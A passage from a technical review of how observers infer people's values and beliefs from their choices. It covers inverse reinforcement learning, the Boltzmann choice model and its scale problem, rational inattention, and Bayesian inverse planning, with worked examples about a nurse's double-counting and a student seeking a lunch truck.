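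The nurse shows how the calculation works. Suppose β is 0.2 per dollar, and she counts the dose a second time on 73% of occasions before the scanner arrives and 31% afterwards. Under the Boltzmann model, counting again must have been worth $5 more to her than skipping it before, and $4 less after. Let L be how bad a wrong dose is for her, and let m be how much she prefers counting to skipping for its own sake. Errors fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so

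0.001 × L + m = 5

0.0001 × L + m = −4.

Subtracting gives L = $10,000 and m = −$5, so she fears harm and finds the count a nuisance. A nurse who counted again 73% of the time both before and after would have L = $0 and m = $5.

The noise in her choices shows the observer how strongly she prefers one action to another. If she always took the better option, the observer would learn only that L was large enough to make her count before and too small to make her count after.

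The calculation also works only if the nurse and the observer have the same beliefs about the scanner. If she fears harm but doesn't trust the machine, she will go on counting 73% of the time, and the calculation will wrongly show that she hates skipping steps. If she doubles every error rate, as the doctor did, the calculation will put L at $20,000. Changing the setting distinguishes between rewards that produce the same behaviour, but it doesn't help separate beliefs from values.

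The two settings also need to be quite different. If the scanner only reduced errors from one in 1,000 to one in 1,100, a $1 mistake in estimating either of her preferences would shift the estimate of L by $11,000. With the tenfold reduction, the same mistake would shift it by about $1,100.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the condition easier to check. An observer who knows how each setting works can write the equations as a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations. For two settings with |S| states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of settings with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required. On a simulated grid where moves sometimes went astray, changing how often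 this happened from 40% to 20% was enough. Watching two agents on the same grid who differed only in how much they discounted the future was also enough.

The "experts" in these results may be different people, but they must share the same reward function. This is a strong assumption when the question is about temperament. If an anxious nurse works on the ward without a scanner and a relaxed nurse works on the ward with one, an observer who assumes they have the same values will attribute the whole difference in their behavior to the equipment. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person while her surroundings change, as investors' surroundings often do, but this requires her values to stay fixed.

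Some values remain hidden no matter how many settings the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any situation with a feature that changes regardless of what people do, like the weather. A nurse cannot control how many emergencies arrive overnight, so her choices do not show how much she dislikes a busy night for its own sake.

That may not matter for predicting what she will do. In one of their simulations, agents crossed a grid on which wind blew them off course. The reward inferred from four agents in different winds was still wrong, but it predicted the best behaviour in new winds. In another, a firm decided how much to invest while its productivity fluctuated. Its decisions at two levels of volatility were enough to predict its decisions at a third, 15 times the higher of the two. But a manager deciding how many emergencies to send to the nurse's ward would like to know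 how much she minds them, and can't learn it this way.

### Giving the person new information

An observer can also change what the person knows about the setting instead of changing the setting itself. Lu (2019) proves in *Bayesian Identification* that this can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities, which ordinary bets cannot do. The observer needs to know how often the person makes each choice under two amounts of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One amount is enough if the observer knows how likely each piece of news is in each state of the world.

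*Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (UCI Social Sciences, 2016), a summary of a talk on the theory, lists two assumptions. The person must update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and news must affect her beliefs but not her tastes. The second assumption is doubtful for some kinds of news. A vivid description of a disease may change both how likely a patient thinks it is and how much she dreads it.

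Information helps because a Bayesian's beliefs after the news must average out to her belief before it. Ann and Beth value every bet on their health the same, although Ann puts her chance of falling ill at 10% and Beth puts hers at 50%. Suppose each takes a test that detects every illness but also comes up positive for one healthy person in nine. After a positive result, Ann thinks her chance of illness is 50% and Beth thinks hers is 90%. After a negative result, both know they are well. Given the same result, they still value every bet the same. But if each is right about her own risk, Ann will test positive 20% of the time and Beth 56% of the time. An observer can therefore tell whether a woman is Ann or Beth by counting how often the test makes her keener on insurance.

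In the last section, however, Beth's true risk was 10%, so she too will test positive 20% of the time, and after each result she will make the same choices as Ann. Their records will be identical, so no analysis of them could tell the two women apart. The method can separate different values from different beliefs only if each result occurs as often as the person expects. After many tests Beth might notice that she tests positive less often than she expected and revise her estimate, but the method does not account for that kind of change in belief.

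Lu suggests using the theory to identify bias in hiring, lending and medical advice. An employer who turns down applicants from some group may dislike them or expect them to do badly. Seeing how her decisions change when she gets better information about applicants could help show which. If her expectations about the group are mistaken, her case raises the same problem as Beth's.

In *Random Choice and Private Information*, Lu (2015) shows that an observer can work out how much information someone has from how widely her choices vary, even if he can't see the information himself. With no news, she has no reason to vary her choices, and with good news sources, her choices follow what she hears. Lu's model treats inconsistency as a sign of information, whereas the Boltzmann model treats it as noise. An observer who picks the wrong interpretation will misjudge either her knowledge or her reliability.

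### Asking people to compare what happened

People can also judge sequences of events that someone else produced. Developers often train AI systems by showing a person two short clips of a system at work and asking which she prefers. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) studied what can be learned from her answers when she has false beliefs about the system's surroundings.

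In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. In clip A the robot takes one step and ends up at the left edge. In clip B it takes two steps along the ordinary route to the treasure. The left edge is a dead end, but the person may think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. An observer needs a model of how she scores the clips, and Marklund and Van Roy compare three such models.

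Partial return is the sum of the rewards within a clip. Clip A scores −1 and clip B scores −2, so this model predicts she will prefer A whatever she believes about the edge. That is implausible, because anyone who knows about the dead end has good reason to prefer B.

Cumulative advantage is the sum of how far each move falls short of the best one available. It can explain why someone who believes in the shortcut prefers A. But an observer who knows that there is no shortcut, and assumes that she knows it too, will mistake her false belief for a goal and conclude that she wants the robot to go to the left edge for its own sake.

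Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V, the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow from the point where the clip stops. Suppose the treasure is worth 10, and one person thinks it is one step beyond the left edge, where clip A stops, and four steps from the end of clip B. Her V is 9 for A and 6 for B, so A scores −1 + 9 = 8 and B scores −2 + 6 = 4. Someone who knows about the dead end might put V at 2 on the left edge, so that A scores 1 and B still scores 4. The first person chooses A and the second chooses B, although they have the same goal. In the model, this difference comes from V.

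The observer can separate the two parts by using clips that end in the same place. V then adds the same amount to both scores, so the person's choice depends only on what happened in the clips. A person who likes the left edge only as a shortcut will not favour a clip that shows more time there if both clips end on the same square.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms:

1. Some reward function expresses the person's preferences among complete futures, including gambles over them. She prefers the gamble with the higher expected total reward in the long run.
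2. She has some picture of how events continue after a clip, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the gamble over complete futures that her picture attaches to it. In this picture, the share of time spent in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where the clip stopped.

Under the theorem, at least one pair of a reward function and a V reproduces all her choices between clips, and in every such pair the reward function expresses her real preferences among complete futures. This holds even if her beliefs about what follows a clip are completely wrong.

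The last condition in the second axiom is more restrictive than it looks, because it requires her to think that events in a clip have only temporary effects on what follows. It excludes someone who thinks one clip ends with a patient permanently cured and the other with him permanently disabled. Many of the decisions people are most careful about have permanent effects like these.

In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. After about 15,000 comparisons each, the method recovered nearly the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger V slowed learning, and using clips that ended on the same square sped it up again. The artificial people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation provides no evidence about how real people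 judge clips.

Whether the method works depends on how people judge moves. If they ignore the future and judge only by partial return, it still works, because V is then zero everywhere. If they judge each move by how far it falls short of the best one, and have false beliefs about which is best, none of the three models recovers their goals. For example, someone who believes in the shortcut would credit the robot for the step to the left itself, and the observer would mistake this credit for reward.

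Marklund and Van Roy argue that comparisons may need weaker assumptions than watching people act, because clips show outcomes as well as actions. This holds for the two nurses. Suppose each compares a shift in which she counted once with a shift in which she counted twice, and the child got the right dose both times. The nurse who fears harm prefers the first, which saved her $5 worth of time and did no harm, and the one who hates skipping steps prefers the second. Neither needs to think about how likely an error was, since she can see that there wasn't one. But the observer has to ask for these judgements, and a nurse may judge a description of a shift differently from a shift she has to work.

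### Watching someone who is still learning

In the results so far, the person knows her own values, even where her beliefs are false. But someone who has just subscribed to a film service may not know whether she prefers thrillers or comedies, and may try both to find out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn from her choices without seeing how much she enjoys each film. It is the only one of these results that covers people who are uncertain about their own values.

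They first assume that she is a no-regret learner. Regret is how much more enjoyment she would have had by always choosing her best option, and a no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her favourite by guessing each time that it is whatever she chose last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from his wrong guesses is at most 1 more than her regret.

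The observer can't learn how strong the viewer's preference is. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She might love thrillers and get nothing from any other film, or she might enjoy all films equally. She would have no regret in either case, so he can't tell from her choices which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that his average error about her rewards will shrink, however long he watches.

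The other model is a Boltzmann learner, whose estimates of her own enjoyment approach the truth but who still chooses with some noise. If she picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, thrillers must be worth about 1/β more to her. Choices she made before she knew what she enjoyed distort these percentages, but they matter less as the record grows. If she learns fast enough, multiplying the number of choices by 100 cuts the observer's average error to roughly a tenth. The observer needs to know β, and also has to fix the total of her rewards because choices reveal only the differences between them.

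When a person's actions affect what she faces next, the method recovers the value of each action including everything that follows from it, but only in states she visits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the observer can also be sure of matching her choice probabilities, by the measure they use, and of finding her best action when she chooses this noisily.

These results do not recover what she believed while she was learning. They also depend on her mistakes disappearing with experience, but some mistakes prevent the experience that would correct them. The commuter who wrongly thinks the bridge is closed never drives that way, so she doesn't find out that it is open and her average regret never shrinks.

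### What each result requires

| What the observer learns | Data he needs | What he assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| How bad one kind of error is compared with another | Yes-or-no decisions, with enough cases near her threshold | She knows the true risks given the evidence she uses, and keeps her expected cost as low as that evidence allows |
| Rewards, up to a constant | Choice frequencies in two or more sufficiently different settings | She has the same values and correct beliefs in every setting, and follows the Boltzmann model with a known β |
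| Beliefs and state-dependent utilities | Choice frequencies under two amounts of information, or one if he knows how the news relates to the facts | She updates by Bayes' rule, news changes her beliefs but not her tastes, and it arrives as often as she expects |
| Rewards, even if her beliefs are false | Choices between clips that show actions and outcomes | She scores a clip by what happens in it plus what she expects to follow, and thinks its effects are temporary |
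| Her favourite action | A record of her choices while she learns | Her average regret shrinks to zero |
| How much she values each action | A record of her choices while she learns | Her estimates approach the truth, and she follows the Boltzmann model with a known β |

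## The Boltzmann model of noisy choice and its critics

Several results in the last section recover how much a person values things, and not only what she likes best, by assuming that she follows the Boltzmann model with a known β. An observer rarely knows β, and her choices alone cannot reveal it. For two options, A and B, the formula comes down to

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (value of A − value of B)).

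Suppose she chooses A 73% of the time. The odds are then about 2.7 to 1, so β times the difference in value must be 1. A could be worth $10 more to her with a β of 0.1 per dollar, or $1 more with a β of 1 per dollar. In the first case she often chooses badly even though she has a fair amount to lose, while in the second she is good at spotting small differences but the options are nearly equal. Watching her make the same choice more times would confirm the 73% but not show which case is true.

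In the calculation for the nurse and the scanner, β was 0.2 per dollar, a wrong dose was as bad for her as losing $10,000, and a second count was as bad as losing $5. An observer who assumed a β of 0.1 would infer $20,000 and $10 from the same record. He would be wrong about both amounts, but right that a wrong dose is 2,000 times as bad for her as one more count. A wrong β multiplies all her inferred values by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratios between them.

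Her manager could try to measure β by paying her $5 for each second count. The bonus would raise how often she counts twice from 73% of the time to 88% if β is 0.2, but only to 82% if β is 0.1. The manager could then express her values in dollars, provided that the bonus doesn't change how carefully she decides. That wouldn't show whether she minds a wrong dose more than a colleague does, because $5 may mean less to her than to the colleague.

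### The same problem in economics

Marketing and transport researchers use the same formula under the name multinomial logit, and they call β the scale. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that few marketing researchers recognised what the scale does to their estimates. More random answers make all the estimated weights smaller. If shoppers in one survey seem to care half as much about price as shoppers in another, they may care just as much but have answered more erratically, for instance because the questions were confusing.

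Some researchers later argued that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is variety in scale, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model that allows for variety in both tastes and scale and compares it, on ten data sets, with models that allow for only one.

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose accept that people differ in scale but argue that random coefficients models cannot separate these differences from differences in taste. Suppose one commuter's choices imply a weight of 2 on each minute saved and 1 on each dollar, and another's imply 4 and 2. The second commuter may care twice as much about both, or may care as much as the first and choose more reliably. An ordinary model with varying tastes already allows for this if it lets the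 weights rise and fall together across people. Models that add a separate distribution for scale fit better, but Hess and Rose attribute this to the added flexibility.

Their argument seems right, since the data depend only on the product of scale and taste. Even when a model attributes all the variation to scale, some of it may be variation in taste that the assumed distributions could not represent.

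Hess and Rose make an exception for models in which scale depends on something the analyst has measured about the person or the situation. They also think it should be possible to separate scale from tastes when a second kind of data bears on scale. Decision time, which a later section covers, is one candidate. But a measured variable helps only if it does not affect tastes. An analyst can reasonably assume that people choose more erratically towards the end of a long questionnaire but still want the same things. An analyst who lets scale depend on age, however, has to assume that old and young people want things equally strongly.

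### Why the formula is exponential

The exponential form follows from several different starting points. In the random utility account, which economists favour, the person always picks what is best for her at that moment, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. For example, the nurse may skip the second count because a child is crying in the next bed. If these unseen influences are independent of one another, add to the value of each option and follow an extreme value distribution, her choices will look to the observer as if they follow Boltzmann probabilities.

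Machine-learning researchers derive the same formula from entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Among all patterns of behaviour that earn a given average reward, the Boltzmann pattern is the least predictable, so an observer who adopts it assumes as little as possible beyond that average. Rawat and Rust show that the two accounts give identical choice probabilities even when people plan ahead, but they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. There is also no clear psychological reason for the unseen influences in the other account to follow an extreme value distribution.

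A third derivation is more relevant to hesitation, because it explains the noise by the cost of finding things out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), consider a person who doesn't know what her options are worth but can investigate at a price. She decides how much to learn and about what, and then takes the option that looks best. The cost is λ (lambda) times the amount by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she has to ask. Her best strategy leads her to choose option i with probability

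P(i) = P₀(i) × exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P₀(j) × exp(vⱼ/λ),

where vᵢ is what option i is really worth and P₀(i) is how often she would choose it on average, given everything she thinks might be true. If the options look alike to her before she investigates, the P₀ terms cancel and she follows the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1/λ.

In this account a low β means that information is expensive, which is a form of epistemic difficulty. Suppose λ is $5 and one of two similar-looking offers is worth $5 more than the other. The chooser will pick the better one 73% of the time. If it is worth $15 more, she will look harder and pick it 95% of the time.

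Matějka and McKay also show that multiplying every payoff by some number affects a person's choices in the same way as dividing the cost of information by that number. Someone who has ten times as much at stake, and finds the facts ten times as hard to learn, will therefore make the same choices. Choices alone can't separate the stakes from the difficulty of learning the facts, just as they can't separate β from the size of the rewards in the Boltzmann model.

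The two people differ in how much effort they put into the decision. By Matějka and McKay's cost formula, the person with $5 at stake and a λ of $5 should put about 55 cents' worth of effort into finding out which offer is better. The person with $50 at stake and a λ of $50 should put in about $5.50 worth. An observer who could see this effort could tell the two cases apart, although the choices are identical.

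Leaving out the P₀ terms causes errors when the options don't look alike in advance. Suppose a commuter expects the train to be better than the bus and takes it 90% of the time on average. On days when the two are equally good, she will still take the train 90% of the time. An observer who applies the plain Boltzmann formula to those days, with a λ of $5, will conclude that she values the train $11 more than the bus, when she only expected it to be better.

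Choices can also help show whether the noise comes from the observer's ignorance or the chooser's. In any random utility model, where the observer is the one who lacks information, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Adding an option can have that effect under rational inattention, where the chooser lacks information and decides how much to gather. For example, a diner who always orders the pasta may read the menu properly after hearing that lobster has been added, and find a soup that was already there and that she prefers to both.

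Rational inattention is the best argument for the Boltzmann model, because it explains why people make fewer mistakes when mistakes have worse consequences. But the argument depends on a particular assumption about how hard information is to acquire, and it describes a single decision. Rawat and Rust point out that extending it to a series of decisions would require tracking how the person's beliefs change as she learns.

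### Too many similar options

The plain formula treats every option as distinct, so its predictions depend on how the observer lists them. If counting again and skipping the count are equally good for the nurse, the formula predicts that she will count again half the time. If the observer instead lists three ways of checking (counting by hand, weighing the dose and asking a colleague), each as good as skipping, the formula predicts that she will check 75% of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960.

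Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the Boltzmann model on 80 people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same route on the left and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% went left. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives an option less weight the more it resembles other options, predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%.

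The second group had only 37 people after exclusions. That was enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction, but the difference from 47.5% could easily have been due to chance. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

The same flaw affects what an observer infers. Under the Boltzmann model, a person's choice of route is weak evidence of what she wants if the route has many close alternatives, because she could easily have taken one of those instead, and strong evidence if the route is unlike any other. In a further study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. For the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, Bobu and colleagues compared each movement with random samples of 10 to 1,000 possible movements. With samples of up to 100, inferences from a single person's movement varied more from sample to sample under the Boltzmann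 model than under their own model. When they pooled all 12 people, however, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The study can't show which model was more accurate, because nobody knew exactly what the participants wanted.

Rational inattention largely answers Debreu's objection. Matějka and McKay prove that a person who knows in advance that two options are equivalent will ignore one of them. The objection applies to an observer who counts options mechanically, and it does not refute the idea that people make worse mistakes less often.

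### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann model also treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer is sure that the walker wants the shortest route, the model still predicts with high confidence that she will take B on the fifth day. Most people would expect her to take A again.

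If the observer doesn't know which route she prefers, treating a habit as a series of independent choices makes him overconfident. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to prefer A or B, and that β times the difference in value is 1 in either case. His odds that she prefers A grow by a factor of 2.7 each day she takes it, reaching 55 to 1 after four days. But if she picked a route on the first day and has followed it ever since, he has seen only one choice, and the odds should be 2.7 to 1. Similarly, if he treated every count as a separate choice, a nurse who has counted each dose twice for ten years because her first hospital required it would seem terrified of errors.

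Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver soup together. The goal of the game is clear, so they could measure how well the model, given the right reward, predicted each player's next action. In all three kitchens, the model did no better than random guessing.

They then tried a model in which a person picks a whole policy, with better policies exponentially more likely, and sticks to it. The model adapted to a player's habits after less than three minutes of her play. It predicted her actions nearly as well as a system trained on recordings of many other players, although it had not been trained on any human play beforehand.

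Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour. This goes too far, since a model that predicts individual moves badly might still identify a player's goal. They did not test whether their own model infers rewards better. Still, their result is strong evidence that real mistakes are not independent. Economists make a similar independence assumption when they treat the unseen influences on a person's choices as unrelated from one period to the next. Rawat and Rust (2026) call this restrictive and say that economists adopt it to keep the computation manageable. Methods that relax it are still slow.

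### Biases mistaken for noise

Some repeated mistakes have a known pattern, such as shortsightedness or optimism. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several such biases to see how each would affect an observer trying to infer their rewards. Most tests used 20 small artificial worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions.

An observer who knew exactly how a person was biased often learned more from her than he would have from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much she wanted to go fast. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward she had, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if she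 cared enough. Watching this second driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward.

Boltzmann noise can help in the same way, as when the nurse's inconsistency showed how strongly she preferred one action to another. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some cases, an observer can learn everything about the reward from Boltzmann behaviour but nothing about it from rational behaviour.

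When the observer instead took a biased person for a Boltzmann chooser, his conclusions were sometimes worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his initial guess. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The observer assumes that she has seen both and concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much to her. The biases did far less damage when he modelled them correctly.

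In many cases, if he knew what kind of bias she had, he did better than with the Boltzmann model even when he was wrong about how strong the bias was. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people and gave most of them a single bias. Their results therefore show how badly the Boltzmann assumption can fail, but not how often it fails with real people, who combine several biases.

### One β for fog and sunshine

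A single β implies that a person is equally reliable in every situation, but drivers, for example, make more mistakes in fog. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing β with a function, β(s), that can take a different value in each state.

This brings the confound back in every state. Suppose a driver brakes for a shape ahead 95% of the time in clear weather and 73% of the time in fog. β times the difference in value between braking and not braking is then about 3 in clear weather and about 1 in fog. Her choices fit both the explanation that fog makes her less reliable and the explanation that she cares less about braking in fog.

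Lerner acknowledges that, with only one person, the model does not determine which numbers describe the reward and which describe reliability. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a reward function but make their mistakes in different places. A shared reward function is a fair assumption when an experimenter has set everyone the same task, but it does not help determine which of two drivers is more afraid of an accident. Lerner recovered the right numbers from simulated agents on a small grid but did not run the planned tests on human players, so there is no evidence yet that the method works on people.

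### Measuring β

If β depends on the person and the task, an observer can try to measure it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) suggest estimating β while the person pursues a known goal, much as psychologists measure people's errors on tasks that pay for correct answers.

In the simulations, people moved around a grid of coloured squares, and an observer had to work out which colours they liked. The observer first estimated β from five responses to each of four known goals, then inferred an unknown goal from another five responses. When people's choices were very noisy, estimating β worked much better than assuming it was 1, and about as well as knowing its true value.

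Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never makes mistakes, her true reward is among those that fit best, whatever β the observer assumes. If she does make mistakes, an observer who assumes a high β takes them too seriously. Suppose she picks an option worth 2 units less to her than the alternative. With an assumed β of 1, her true reward gives that choice a probability of 12%. With a β of 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the observer will reject her true reward in favour of almost any reward that makes the mistake look deliberate.

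They therefore advise guessing a low β when a good estimate isn't available. This is sound advice for a system that only has to act on the person's behalf, because multiplying all her rewards by the same number doesn't change what is best for her, but it would mislead an observer who wants to know how much she has to lose. Halving β doubled the harm that the nurse appeared to assign to a wrong dose, and an assistant relying on that figure would too often delay other patients for a second count.

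Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each pursued five known goals. For each goal, participants gave five demonstrations, using slippery controls that made it hard to move as intended, and answered five questions about which of two paths was better. The researchers estimated β from four of the goals and used it to try to infer the fifth. The estimated β worked better than the default of 1 for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

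The benefit was especially large when the system could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. In simulations, it learned more about reliable people from demonstrations and more about unreliable people from comparisons. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of paths, many of which reveal little about the goal, and a very noisy person is likely to take one of those.

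Seven people is a small sample. The method also assumes that someone pursues an experimenter's goal as reliably as her own, and Ghosal and colleagues admit that this may be hard to arrange. If the nurse's β is half as large with practice doses as with real ones, an observer who relies on the practice value will conclude that she fears harming a child twice as much as she does.

Measuring β also improved the inferences about simulated people who were shortsighted or who judged an experience mainly by its best moment, although the observer usually did much worse than one who knew the exact bias. It did not help with people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about what would happen. The β that fitted them best changed from one goal to the next, and when the bias was extreme, no reward function explained their behaviour well at any β. These people had false beliefs about the odds, so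 an observer would do better to work out what they believed than to fit a single number for their reliability.

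## Algorithms that infer beliefs and goals together

An observer who suspects that a person is mistaken can try to infer her beliefs and her goals at the same time. Most algorithms for this work in the same way. The observer lists the beliefs and goals she might have. For each pair, he works out what a good planner with that belief and that goal would do, usually with some Boltzmann noise, and how likely this makes the actions he saw. He then applies Bayes' rule:

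P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal).

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible he found the pair before he saw her do anything.

Computer scientists call this inverse planning because it works from actions back to the plan behind them. Psychologists who use it to explain how people read one another call it Bayesian theory of mind. Early versions assumed that the person being observed knew everything relevant about her surroundings. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled how people infer beliefs and desires together.

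### A walk past the lunch trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots on a campus. From her office door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. She walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that she was hoping for Mexican food, although no Mexican truck is in the scene.

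Some invented numbers show how the algorithm reaches the same conclusion. Suppose that going to look costs her $2 worth of time, wherever she ends up eating. She turned back, so let us assume that she likes Korean food better than Lebanese. Looking then pays only if she finds the Mexican truck and prefers it. If she thinks the chance of finding it is p, her expected gain is

p × (value of a Mexican lunch − value of a Korean lunch) − $2.

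If she likes Korean food best, she loses the $2. The observer considers three tastes and two beliefs, starts with all six combinations equally likely, and uses the Boltzmann model with a β of 1 per dollar.

| Her taste | Her p | Gain from looking | Chance that she looks | Observer's probability afterwards (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean best | 25% | −$2 | 12% | 4% |
| Korean best | 75% | −$2 | 12% | 4% |
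| Mexican better by $4 | 25% | −$1 | 27% | 9% |
| Mexican better by $4 | 75% | $1 | 73% | 25% |
| Mexican better by $12 | 25% | $1 | 73% | 25% |
| Mexican better by $12 | 75% | $7 | 99.9% | 34% |

Before she set off, the observer thought there was a 67% chance that she liked Mexican food best, and now he thinks it is 92%. He has learned much less about what she believed, since his probability that her p was 75% has risen only from 50% to 62%.

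Two of the rows are tied. A student with a mild preference who thinks the truck is probably there gains as much from looking as a student with a strong preference who thinks it probably isn't. A student's decision depends only on the strength of her preference multiplied by the probability that the truck is there, just as the rule for checking depends only on the chance of an error multiplied by how bad the error would be.

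### Comparing the algorithm with human judges

Baker and colleagues' full model computes what the student can see from each place she stands, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as she walks, and treats every step as slightly undesirable. Sixteen people watched 73 animations of such walks and rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what she had expected to find in the far spot. The model's estimates correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for her desires and 0.78 for her beliefs.

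Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict the belief ratings, and its correlation with the desire ratings fell to 0.72. A version that ignored the effort of walking did similarly badly. An observer therefore needs to allow for false beliefs even to predict what people would say she likes. A simple rule based on which way she walked, with weights fitted to the ratings, did as well as the full model on beliefs but worse on desires.

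The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. The animations fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. The model captured the differences between types very well, but within a type, its predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings. People may not have paid much attention to differences within a type.

In a second experiment, participants knew which food the person preferred but could not see where the carts were, and had to infer the carts' locations from her search. This is the same kind of inference as using a driver's braking to detect a hidden pedestrian. Across 19 animations, the correlation was 0.91.

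### A detour to the light

Engineers call the problem inverse optimal control when it involves continuous movements, such as reaching for a cup. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for an observer who sees only where an agent goes. One of its tests closely resembles the problem of working out why someone hesitates.

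An agent must reach a target in a room with a light on one side, and has 50 time steps to do it. At each step it gets a reading of its own position, and the further it is from the light, the worse the reading:

reading = position + σ × (distance from the light) × random noise.

It tries to keep the following total low:

(final distance from the target)² + the sum over all steps of [½ × (effort)² + c × (distance from the light)²].

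Here σ (sigma) measures how badly the agent sees, and c measures how much it likes being near the light for its own sake. An agent with poor sight and no liking for the light first goes to the light, away from the target, to find out where it is. An agent that ignores its uncertainty heads straight for the target, unless c is large enough that it goes to the light anyway. The detour could therefore mean either that the agent sees poorly or that it likes the light.

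For each candidate σ and c, the method calculates how the agent would move given any belief about its position, and how it would revise that belief after each reading. The observer sees neither the readings nor the beliefs, so the method keeps track of what the agent might currently believe and how likely each possibility is. At every step it predicts the agent's next position, compares this with where the agent actually went, and updates those probabilities. It then picks the σ and c that make the whole path most likely. (It uses no prior over σ and c, so this is maximum likelihood estimation and not Bayesian inference about them.)

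We can tell the two causes apart because poor sight, unlike liking the light, also makes the agent steer by bad readings. This causes errors that are larger far from the light.

Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with a σ of 0.2 and a c of zero. Their method recovered values close to both, so it correctly attributed the detour to poor sight. A standard IRL method, which has no model of what the agent cannot see, inferred the right target but attributed the detour to a desire to be in that part of the room.

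This example clearly shows how an observer can mistake information-seeking for a taste, but it uses only one setting of the parameters. In a broader test, Straub and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of target, σ and c, and simulated 50 trajectories for each. The standard method could not estimate σ, but its estimates of c were about as good as the new method's, and its estimates of the target were better. Because c was always at least 0.01, every simulated agent liked the light at least a little, so the test doesn't measure how often the standard method infers a taste that isn't there.

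The new method did much better on four other tasks, whose unknowns included the cost of effort and the amount of noise in the agent's movements. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

| Task | Method that models what the agent can see | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 12% | 221% |
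| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 41% | 382% |

All the data, including the data for reaching and walking, came from simulated agents. These agents planned and updated their beliefs with the same routines that the method assumes. The results show that the calculation works if its assumptions are true, which was not obvious beforehand, but they are not evidence that people meet those assumptions.

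The light–dark test also leaves out two possible causes of hesitation. The observer knew how much missing the target mattered compared with effort, so it did not have to infer the stakes, but an agent that cared more about accuracy would also have had more reason to visit the light. The agent also knew exactly how bad its sight was. An agent that saw well but thought it saw badly would make the detour without the errors that poor sight causes, and the method might well attribute the detour to a liking for light.

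Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when a belief has more than one peak, as when someone thinks her keys are either in the car or at the office. They also warn that adding unknowns will make it harder to find a unique answer.

### People who are wrong about the world

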